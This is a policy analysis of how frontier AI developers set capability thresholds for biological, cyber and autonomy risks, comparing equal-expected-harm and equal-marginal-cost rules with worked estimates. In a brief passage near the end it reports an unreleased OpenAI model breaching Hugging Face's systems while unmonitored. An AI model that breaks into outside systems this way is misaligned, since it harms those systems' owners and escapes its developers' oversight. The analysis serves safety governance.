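# Equal expected harm versus equal marginal cost in setting AI capability thresholds

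## Capability thresholds and what equal strictness could mean

In a frontier safety framework, a company that builds the most advanced AI models states which dangerous abilities it tests for and which protections it will apply once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar documents. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks.

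Frontier AI safety policies centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must apply stated safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve such policies by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes the thresholds as points where an ability "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations".

Companies set separate thresholds for different kinds of danger. The relevant domains here are CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), cyber, and autonomy, which includes AI systems that automate AI research. A company could be strict in one domain and lax in another and have trouble noticing, because helping someone culture a pathogen and speeding up a research laboratory have no obvious common unit. Comparing how strict two thresholds are requires a common scale. Two candidates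 are the expected harm from a model exactly at the threshold and the cost of the last bit of risk reduction that the safeguards provide.

### From test to safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, describes the usual process. A developer identifies the key risks, sets thresholds for them, and tests its models. If a model has crossed a threshold and could enable serious harm, the developer adds safeguards.

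OpenAI went through this sequence in 2026 with a model called Astra. The company rates cyber ability at two levels, High and Critical, and had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, at High. After testing Astra and consulting experts, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. It then gathered more evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model meets the Critical threshold because, given suitable tools and access, it can discover flaws that nobody knew about in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to attack through them, with no human directing the work along the way. That finding obliged the company to apply stronger safeguards.

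A company that applies safeguards as soon as it cannot rule out a capability is stricter than one that waits for a positive finding, even if their written thresholds are identical. Forecasts can also affect whether a company counts a threshold as met. In a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met that threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

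Test results alone seldom settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had passed CB-1 but not CB-2. To test that model's successor, Anthropic had expert teams attempt demanding biological tasks with the new model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, though no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that these results fall short of CB-2, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what higher number would have crossed it.

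Cost can also influence the judgement of whether a threshold has been reached. According to Williams and Freund, one reason Anthropic gave for rewriting its policy in February 2026 was that reaching the old version's higher thresholds would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause in development. That gave the company a motive not to declare those thresholds reached.

### The wordings in force

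A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the tools available in 2021 would have allowed, and a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. This wording comes from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, as quoted in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The wording may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the document.

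Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its first chemical and biological threshold covers systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The second covers systems that can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit to develop a new weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. The policy has no radiological or nuclear threshold. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed both categories in February without giving a reason.

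OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capability applies to a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model can do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

Anthropic had no cyber threshold in version 3.0 of its policy, and nothing in its public documents suggests that it has added one since. Before that version, cyber operations were only under "active assessment", and the February rewrite dropped even that. The change log for later versions up to May lists no cyber addition, and the July table covers only chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has headings for revised thresholds on AI research and novel weapons but none for cyber. In November the company still reported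 its cyber tests in a separate chapter from the tests its scaling policy requires.

Anthropic still has safeguards for cyber. To comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, it publishes a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyber offence in a system of tiers. It also restricts cyber work on its public models quite heavily. A company can therefore have costly safeguards in a domain where its main safety policy sets no threshold, and comparing thresholds alone would miss them.

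Anthropic's autonomy test requires either that its models be able to replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or that the company "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automated research. Doubling is more demanding than it may sound. If a normal year multiplies effective computing scale by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81. A separate threshold covers misaligned systems, meaning ones that might pursue goals their developers did not intend, when people rely on them heavily and give them access to sensitive assets. OpenAI's nearest category is AI self-improvement, which it tracks because faster capability gains could create new challenges for human control. The commentary on OpenAI's framework considers the High threshold in this category suitably low because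 models below it are not frightening.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1 from 17 April, covers CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation as kinds of misuse, and groups machine-learning research with misalignment as a second type of risk, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Version 3.0, from September 2025, explains the method. The company traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets the threshold at the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to do so. The same standard, "heightened risk of severe harm", applies in every domain.

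### Why the wordings cannot be ranked

DeepMind's method looks like the most promising basis for a comparison because it holds the severity of the outcome constant, but it does not hold the likelihood constant. A minimal set of capabilities makes a severe outcome possible, and two equally severe outcomes can differ a thousandfold in likelihood once a model makes them possible.

OpenAI's biological threshold has a similar gap. According to the commentary on OpenAI's framework, the text leaves unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If a million people have the relevant background, the threshold could mean enabling a hundred of them or all of them, a 10,000-fold difference.

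Even within biology, OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds differently. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares it with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons requires catastrophic potential, but OpenAI refers to "known biological or chemical threats" without specifying how large they must be. Each difference makes a threshold more or less strict, but no one can tell from the text by how much.

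Strictness is even harder to compare across domains. The biological thresholds concern what a person could do with help, OpenAI's cyber threshold concerns which obstacles to an attack disappear, and Anthropic's research threshold concerns how fast the whole field of AI progresses. We can't tell from their wording alone whether "meaningful" assistance to a novice is a stricter threshold than a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

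A threshold also determines which protections a company applies, so two companies could act at the same level of ability but apply very different protections. Some protections start early. Google DeepMind (2025) states that it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches the critical level.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold sets a limit directly on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people." A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as "can help a novice make a known pathogen." In practice, people sometimes use the terms interchangeably. Anthropic's policy, for example, at one point uses "risk thresholds" for the thresholds in its own capability table.

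The distinction between capability and risk thresholds matters because risk depends on more than a model's abilities. It also depends, among other things, on how many people want to do harm, how good the defences are, and the release condition, which is whether the developer publishes the model's weights, offers it through a public interface, limits it to vetted users or keeps it in-house. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model released under different conditions. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone with strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and gives vetted users direct access to Mythos with looser ones. Both would meet the same capability thresholds, but they might not meet the same risk thresholds.

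Developers use capability thresholds because they can test what a model does but have to estimate how people will use it. Some have moved toward stating risk directly. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risk that remains after its safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before a company continues certain training runs, though OpenAI presents full safety cases as an aspiration. Neither practice by itself provides a numerical limit that would apply across domains.

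### Expected harm, average cost and marginal cost

Putting different domains on one scale requires a quantity they share. Expected harm (H) is probability times severity, summed over scenarios, per year, counting only the harm that the model adds. If the yearly chance of some attack is 0.4% without the model and 0.5% with it, only the extra 0.1 percentage points count. Take an invented model that adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a 200-billion-dollar disaster and a 20% yearly chance of a 500-million-dollar one:

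```
H = (0.001 × 200,000) + (0.2 × 500)
  = 200 + 100 = 300 million dollars a year
```

Dollars are a convenience. Deaths would do equally well, provided every domain used the same unit.

If this model sits exactly at a threshold, the 300 million is its trigger harm: the expected harm before the newly required safeguards apply. Suppose a first layer of safeguards costs society 10 million dollars a year and removes 200 million of expected harm, and a second layer costs another 30 million and removes a further 20 million. Residual harm, what remains afterwards, is then 80 million. The cost of the safeguards per dollar of harm averted depends on how one asks:

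```
Average cost  = (10 + 30) / (200 + 20) = 0.18 dollars
Marginal cost = 30 / 20                = 1.50 dollars
```

The whole package looks well worth its average cost. But judged by marginal cost, which is the cost of the last step alone, the second layer costs more than the harm it prevents. The same reasoning applies to where a threshold is set. Lowering it extends the safeguards to weaker models, where there is usually less harm to prevent, but the cost may be nearly as large.

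### The two rules

The equal-harm rule sets thresholds so that expected harm at the trigger is the same in every domain. Statutes such as SB 53 take a related approach by attaching specific harm figures to terms like "catastrophic risk". The equal-cost rule sets thresholds so that the last unit of risk removed costs the same in every domain. Economists call this the equimarginal principle.

The choice between the two rules determines which domain's safeguards start first. Suppose expected harm from cyber misuse and from biological misuse grows at the same pace as models improve, but averting a dollar of cyber harm costs five times as much because the safeguards interfere with so much legitimate security work. Both sets of safeguards would start together under the equal-harm rule, while the equal-cost rule would start the biological ones earlier and the cyber ones later.

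The choice of threshold also determines who bears the burden. Anthropic's public models block most cyber work, so defenders who need that help must apply for one of three tiers of access (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The company accepts that its filters on Fable 5.1 will also stop some harmless requests. A later cyber threshold would spare those users but leave more of the loss with the organisations that attackers hit. Other safeguards burden the developer first. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. For automated research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work inside the company and have AI systems search the logs for threats. Anthropic would pay for this, but most of the benefit of the lower risk would go to people outside the company.

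## Setting every threshold at the same expected harm

The equal-harm rule sets one yearly harm level, H*, for every domain. The threshold in each domain is the capability T at which expected harm reaches that level, or H(T) = H*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a way to find this threshold. A company or regulator first decides how much risk it will accept. It then builds a risk model, which traces how a capability could lead to harm, and uses it to find the capability at which risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards.

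### From a harm level to a capability

Suppose H* is 1 billion dollars a year. A very simple risk model for misuse multiplies the number of attempts, the amount by which an AI model raises the chance of success, and the damage from each success. With invented inputs:

```
H(T) = attempts a year × added chance of success × damage per success

Biology:  2      × 1% × 50 billion = 1 billion dollars a year
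Cyber:    10,000 × 5% × 2 million  = 1 billion dollars a year
```

With these numbers, the biological threshold is the point where a model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, and the cyber threshold is the point where it raises that chance by five percentage points. Loss of control has no attackers to count, so its threshold is based on the yearly chance that a model causes a disaster. If such a disaster would cost a trillion dollars, the threshold is a 0.1% chance per year.

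A developer still has to turn "one percentage point" into something it can test. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a biological attack into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release, and asking separate assessors to estimate the added risk at each stage. If attackers have a 50% chance of completing each of the five stages, and the stages are independent, they succeed 3.1% of the time. A model that raises every stage from 50% to 53% raises their chance of success to 4.2%. A model that raises only one stage, from 50% to 66%, raises it to 4.1%. Both models are at the threshold, but a test for a large gain in one skill would catch only the second.

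Nobody has a complete risk model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers to start with a limited, defined set of scenarios because modelling all of them is extremely difficult. This is sensible, but it biases the comparison between risks. If a company has modelled most of the ways a cyberattack could cause harm but only a few of the ways it could lose control of an AI system, it will set its autonomy threshold too late, even though both thresholds are nominally set at the same H*.

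The choice of H* affects a threshold's position less when harm rises steeply with ability. If harm grows tenfold with each model generation in one domain and only doubles in another, doubling H* delays the threshold by about a third of a generation in the first and by a whole generation in the second. People who disagree about H* by a factor of two may therefore disagree very little about where to set the threshold in the first domain.

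### The case for a common level

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds for cyber and CBRN risks can use the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, and so can be set at the same level. They write that doing this well leads to a consistent allocation of safety resources. A company that sets its capability thresholds without estimating risk may unintentionally tolerate far more harm in one domain than in another.

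This is a persuasive argument against accidental inconsistency. The wordings now in force can't be ranked by strictness, so a company can't notice such a gap by rereading its own policy. But the argument supports estimating risk more than it supports setting thresholds at equal harm. The paper acknowledges that a company could get the same benefit by estimating its risks and allocating resources accordingly, without any risk threshold.

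Equal thresholds are consistent in one sense, because a company tolerates the same expected harm in every domain before it acts, but its spending may still prevent more harm per dollar in some domains than in others. For example, if the next million dollars would avert $5 million of biological harm or $1 million of cyber harm, the company could reduce total harm by moving money from cyber to biology. The equal-cost rule starts from this objection.

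The paper recommends using risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds, but not to determine them by solving H(T) = H*, because risk estimates for AI are still unreliable. In 2024 it found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that was. It warned that ignoring likelihood can make thresholds too restrictive, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may improve its defences.

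### Where the level could come from

Regulators in other industries have determined acceptable levels of risk in three main ways, according to Koessler and colleagues. Some look at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. Most seem to copy limits from other industries or countries. A few weigh costs and benefits systematically.

Copying gives a very wide range of answers. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances treats a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels draws that line at 1 in a billion. In expected deaths:

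```
British limit:  1,000 × 1/10,000         = 0.1 deaths a year
Swiss limit:    1,000 × 1/1,000,000,000  = 0.000001 deaths a year
```

The two limits differ by a factor of 100,000, and both are far stricter than the example's H* of 1 billion dollars a year. If a death counts as 10 million dollars, the British limit comes to 1 million dollars a year, a thousandth of H*. A defender of the larger figure could reply that a limit for one tunnel has little bearing on a technology used worldwide. That is fair, but it also means that we can't choose H* by copying such a limit.

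Weighing costs against benefits is also difficult because benefits are hard to measure. Maritime regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit should offset the risk of one death, and they used company revenue as the measure of benefit. For AI companies, revenue would leave out much of the value of, say, a basic scientific discovery.

Cost-benefit analysis can also break the equal-harm rule. Koessler and colleagues note that a regulator can set a looser limit when benefits are greater or safeguards cost more. A regulator who did this separately for each domain would end up with a different H* in each. To keep H* equal, the regulator would have to weigh the benefits once, for the technology as a whole, and apply the result to every domain.

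The paper describes regulators as the most legitimate source of such a number. A bill in the New York State Senate would require a state office to adopt, by July 2028, minimum standards that prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office could supply the number by defining "unreasonable" with a yearly figure, though the phrase doesn't require it to.

### Severity without probability

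Lawmakers have so far put numbers on the severity of harm but not on its probability. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

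Neither law gives a numerical probability. A billion-dollar incident has an expected annual harm of 100 million dollars if its yearly chance is 10%, but 100,000 dollars if the chance is 0.01%. Lawyers could argue over whether the smaller chance is "material", and the figures in the statute would not settle the question.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the same gap at a much higher level of severity. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored a framework with this severity line 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers, because it attaches no probability to any specific risk.

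To comply with the law, OpenAI also publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses a severity line of more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars. OpenAI therefore has two severity lines that are a few hundred times apart in dollars. It says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control. It also says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it gives no figure for "acceptable".

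These definitions do contain one thing the equal-harm rule needs, a rough exchange rate between people and money. If the casualties and the financial damage in SB 53's definition are equally bad, one death or serious injury counts as about 20 million dollars. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft set the line at more than 100 people. The original RAISE Act set it at 100 or more, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate. At 100 people, the implied rate was 10 million dollars. The figures in OpenAI's definition, thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars, suggest a rate nearer 100 million.

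The exchange rate affects which domain's safeguards start first. Suppose a biological risk is expected to cause 50 deaths a year, and a cyber risk 1 billion dollars of damage. The two risks are equal at California's rate, but at OpenAI's the biological risk is five times as large, so the same H* would trigger biological safeguards well before cyber ones.

Because the legal definition of catastrophe counts only harm from a "single incident", it also covers some domains less well than others. A thousand AI-assisted thefts of 5 million dollars each would cost 5 billion dollars, yet none would come close to the statutory minimum. Expected harm, as used in this comparison, would include all of them, so a threshold derived from H* could require cyber safeguards where the legal definition does not apply.

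### Harm before or after safeguards

"The same harm at the threshold" could refer to trigger harm, before the new safeguards apply, or to residual harm, after they do:

```
Trigger harm  = H(T)
Residual harm = (1 − e) × H(T)
```

Here e is the fraction of harm that the safeguards remove. Suppose they remove 90% of biological harm but only 50% of cyber harm. If both thresholds are set at a trigger harm of 1 billion dollars a year, the public still faces 100 million dollars a year of biological harm and 500 million of cyber harm. Someone who wants people to be equally safe from both would object to this.

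To leave 1 billion dollars of harm after safeguards in each domain, the company would solve (1 − e)H(T) = H* for each threshold T. Biological safeguards would start later, when harm without safeguards reaches 10 billion dollars rather than the 2 billion for cyber, because they prevent a larger share of the harm.

Safeguards start only when a model reaches the threshold, so a model just short of the biological threshold would carry nearly 10 billion dollars of expected harm with no new protection. Equal residual harm is therefore a poor rule for deciding when the first set of safeguards should begin.

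This approach makes more sense for deciding when to add more safeguards. Once the first safeguards are running, a company can set the next threshold where the harm they fail to prevent rises back to H*. In the example, this happens when harm without safeguards would be $10 billion in biology and $2 billion in cyber. The better the first safeguards are, the longer the company can wait before adding more, and the model never runs without safeguards when expected harm is ten times the limit.

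Existing commitments use both trigger harm and residual harm. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in Koessler et al.), which describes trigger harm. In its governance framework, OpenAI bases the decision to deploy on residual risk. A company can reasonably use trigger harm to decide when to act and residual harm to decide whether it has done enough, but anyone comparing two domains has to use the same measure for both.

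### Added risk or total risk

Expected harm here includes only the harm a model adds. Counting total harm would make the rule unusable in any domain with a long history of harm. If cybercrime already cost 100 billion dollars a year, total harm would exceed an H* of 1 billion before anyone had trained a model.

Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues also prefer to measure the added risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For a new danger, such as an AI system acting outside anyone's control, added and total risk are nearly the same.

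Deciding what to compare a model with is harder. Suppose a company releases ten models, each adding 900 million dollars of yearly harm beyond the one before. If the company compares each model with its predecessor, none reaches the threshold of 1 billion dollars, even though together they add 9 billion a year. With a fixed comparison, like OpenAI's with the tools of 2021, the second model would exceed the threshold, at 1.8 billion.

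But under a fixed comparison, a company is also held responsible for harm that its rivals' models already make possible. Yet if every company may instead subtract the harm it expects from its competitors' releases, then according to the paper, each could behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

California's lawmakers took a position in between. Under SB 53, a risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of broadly trained model behind chatbots. A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a web page to show that its model adds nothing, but not to a rival's chatbot.

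Decisions about timing and causation also affect some domains more than others. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month window would fit the business cycle, but developing a biological weapon may take several years, so much of the harm would fall outside the window. One solution is to assign harm to the year in which the attackers used the model, regardless of when the attack happens.

For automated AI research, the rule for deciding which harms a model caused may matter more than H*. The paper's example of a workable rule counts harm that results directly from developing, deploying or using a model, and excludes indirect effects such as harm to workers whom AI displaces. Much of any harm from a model that speeds up research would come through the more capable systems that follow. Under a strict rule, the model's expected harm could therefore be close to zero and the threshold would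 hardly ever trigger, while a loose rule could attribute almost every later harm from AI to the model.

### How finely to divide the domains

A limit of 1 billion dollars of expected harm a year in each of three domains permits a total of 3 billion dollars a year. If a company splits CBRN into biological and chemical weapons, with a separate limit for each, the permitted total rises to 4 billion, even though neither the technology nor the danger has changed.

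Koessler and colleagues say that the fewer scenarios a limit covers, the stricter it should be, because it covers a smaller part of the overall risk. Their example comes from American rocket launches. Regulators used to cap the expected number of public casualties at 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They then replaced the three limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards together, which is close to the previous total of 90.

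The change allows more risk from one hazard when the others pose less. A launch with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the other two hazards would have failed the old test but passes the new one.

AI regulators could copy this by setting one limit of 3 billion dollars across all domains. A company would then gain nothing from relabelling. But a pooled limit would not determine any individual threshold, because a developer could allow 2.8 billion dollars of harm in cyber and 100 million in each of the other domains. The developer would need some other principle to divide the total, and the cost of reducing each risk is an obvious candidate.

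It is possible but clumsy to keep separate limits while holding the total fixed. If the total stays at 3 billion dollars and four domains share it equally, each gets 750 million. The autonomy threshold then becomes stricter because the CBRN domain was split in two. If the two halves share the old domain's 1 billion instead, autonomy and cyber keep their limits, but the four domains no longer have equal limits.

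Companies and lawmakers already divide AI risks into different categories. OpenAI's governance framework lists four: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. California's SB 53 lists three kinds of dangerous conduct, one of which covers both cyberattacks and crimes such as murder and theft when a model commits them without meaningful human oversight. A limit of 1 billion dollars of expected harm per category would therefore allow a third more total harm under OpenAI's list than under California's.

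The same arithmetic applies to developers. If five companies each stay within a total of $3 billion in expected harm, together they may add $15 billion. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour, which lets total risk grow with traffic, while nuclear regulators set them per reactor-year. A limit on expected harm from AI has to specify whether it applies to each model, each company or the whole industry, and H* would have to be lower for smaller units.

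### Growth after the trigger

Two domains can have the same expected harm on the day their thresholds trigger and very different harm a year later. Starting from 1 billion dollars a year:

```
Harm after 12 months = 1 billion × 2^(12 / doubling time in months)

Doubling every 6 months:   2^2   = 4.0 billion dollars a year
Doubling every 24 months:  2^0.5 = 1.4 billion dollars a year
```

If harm grows smoothly, the faster domain adds about 2.2 billion dollars over that first year and the slower one about 1.2 billion. Safeguards that remove a constant share of the harm reduce all these figures by the same proportion. A year is a realistic interval because SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year.

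A company can allow for growth by setting its triggers lower. To keep harm before safeguards from passing 1 billion dollars within a year, it would set the trigger at 250 million in the faster domain and at about 710 million in the slower one. Harm would then be equal across the domains at the end of the company's planning period instead of on the day the thresholds trigger. Equal harm at the end of that period is arguably what people who favour the rule care about.

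Growth can come from newer models that pass the same threshold without reaching the next one, or from new uses of an old model. In its governance framework, OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because developers keep finding better ways to draw them out. Growth is a particular concern in domains where harm rises steeply with ability. A mistake about H* hardly moves the threshold there, but each new model beyond it adds a great deal of harm.

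Cyber ability has recently grown fast. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that OpenAI's models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold. By September 2026, it had designated Astra as its first model at Critical, the level above. Test scores are a poor guide to the growth of harm, though, because they can't exceed 100%, while harm can keep growing.

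Starting early also depends on a forecast, which can be badly wrong. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) covered changes that OpenAI made after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models at least as capable as Sol, which it had rated High rather than Critical.

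## Expected-harm estimates for cyber, biological and AI research thresholds

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola, Ball, Lafuerza and colleagues tried to set minimum thresholds for cyberattack, biological weapons and automated AI research that every frontier developer could adopt. They planned to base the two misuse thresholds, cyber and biological, on expected harm, but produced a dollar estimate only for cyber. They based the AI research threshold on the speed of AI progress instead.

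The misuse estimates follow the six steps in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). A modeller chooses attack scenarios, splits each into factors such as the number of attackers and their chance of success, and estimates those factors for a world without AI. The modeller then picks a test of AI ability, asks experts how each factor would change as models score higher on it, and combines the answers by simulation. Done well, this would give a range of yearly harm for each test score. Applying the equal-harm rule requires a curve of harm against test score, because the threshold T is the solution to H(T) = H*.

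### What cybercrime already costs

Published estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime run from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 of these estimates and produces a new one from an American survey of individuals, a British government survey of businesses, and figures for security spending. It scales both surveys up to the whole world.

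```
Direct losses of individuals            $200 billion a year
Losses and clean-up costs of businesses $200 billion a year
Spending on defence                     $100 billion a year
Total                                   $500 billion a year
90% interval                            $100 billion to $1 trillion
```

The total covers online fraud as well as hacking. It leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and harm to national security, which are harder to price.

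Against a baseline of $500 billion a year, a 0.2% rise in cybercrime due to AI would add $1 billion a year, a 2% rise $10 billion, and a 20% rise $100 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that the data are too patchy for anyone to observe such increases directly. With an H* of $1 billion, a developer would have to act on a 0.2% change in a total that is uncertain by a factor of ten, and nobody could check afterwards whether the developer had acted at the right moment.

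### How the cyber estimate reaches $67.9 billion

Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, which they group into five tiers by the attacker's skill. For each kind they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They then assume that AI adds some extra attempts, which succeed at a rate of their own. Two of the ten look like this:

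```
Phishing and account takeover
  Without AI:   80 million × 10% × $10,000          = $80 billion a year
  Added by AI:  20% × 80 million × 12% × $10,000    = $19.2 billion a year

Ransomware and network takeover at large companies
  Without AI:   50,000 × 50% × $4 million           = $100 billion a year
  Added by AI:  10% × 50,000 × 60% × $4 million     = $12 billion a year
```

The 60% comes from a test of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. The model completed a full 32-step attack on TLO, a simulated network from the UK AI Security Institute, in 6 of 10 attempts.

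The expected harm from all ten kinds of attack totals $67.9 billion a year if a model as capable as Mythos Preview were available through a public interface. About 73% of that, or $49.65 billion, comes from the two least skilled tiers, which cover phishing, common malware, email fraud and ransomware against small firms. Skilled criminals account for $18 billion. The two top tiers, which include attacks on power grids and other state-level operations, add only $0.25 billion because the team assumes that a model at this level would help such attackers very little.

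The estimate changes greatly with the release condition and the baseline. In billions of dollars a year:

| Release condition | Baseline $100 billion | Baseline $500 billion | Baseline $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public interface | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public interface with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted users only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
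| Internal use only | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, the amount in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but note that the law refers to a single incident rather than a yearly total. The estimate for a public interface exceeds $1 billion even at the lowest baseline, while the estimate for vetted access is always below it. They don't consider the vetted-access result settled, because it depends on exposure figures that nobody has measured.

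### Which cyber inputs are guesses

Only two inputs to the $67.9 billion figure, the $500 billion baseline and the 6 completions out of 10, come from outside the paper. Anterola and colleagues chose the rest. They set the number of attempts, success rates and damages for the ten kinds of attack so that the total would be $500 billion, so the large share from low-skill attacks is an assumption. They also chose how many extra attempts AI would cause and how much each release condition would limit attackers' access. For example, they count open weights as twice the exposure of a public interface. They acknowledge these choices and call the figures a first-pass calibration.

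Even the input from the test is uncertain. The same paper also estimates the chance of completing such an attack by multiplying the chances of success at each phase, most of which come from an earlier model of ransomware attacks on small businesses. This gives 8.4%, compared with 60% from the simulated network. Using 8.4% instead lowers the estimated harm from skilled criminals from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion, and the total to about $52 billion.

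Some of the simplifications make the estimate too low. The formula includes only the extra attempts, so it leaves out any help AI gives attackers who were already active. If the success rate of existing phishing attempts also rose from 10% to 12%, that would add another $16 billion a year. The team also ties the number of extra attempts to the number of human attackers, although an autonomous system might let one person launch far more attacks than anyone can today.

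Other assumptions make the estimate too high. A fifth of the baseline is spending on defence, which the model divides among successful attacks as if each had caused a share of it. Excluding that spending lowers the estimate from $67.9 billion to about $54 billion. The model also assumes that AI does not help defenders. The estimate would fall to $43.1 billion if better defences cancelled half the added harm from low-skill attacks, and to $18.25 billion if they cancelled all of it.

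The expected harm from a public release stays far above the $1 billion reference under any of these corrections. The claim that it exceeds the reference is therefore fairly robust within this model, but the estimate of how far it exceeds it is not.

### The proposed cyber trigger

The team's proposed minimum threshold for cyber is based on full completions of the attack on the simulated network, not on the dollar figures. A model would trigger extra safeguards once its completion rate is distinguishable from zero, given a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). No model had completed the attack before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts in April, the same month as Mythos Preview.

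Applying the harm model on either side of this trigger gives:

```
No full completions:                $49.9 billion a year
2 of 10 (GPT-5.5):                  $55.9 billion a year
6 of 10 (Claude Mythos Preview):    $67.9 billion a year
```

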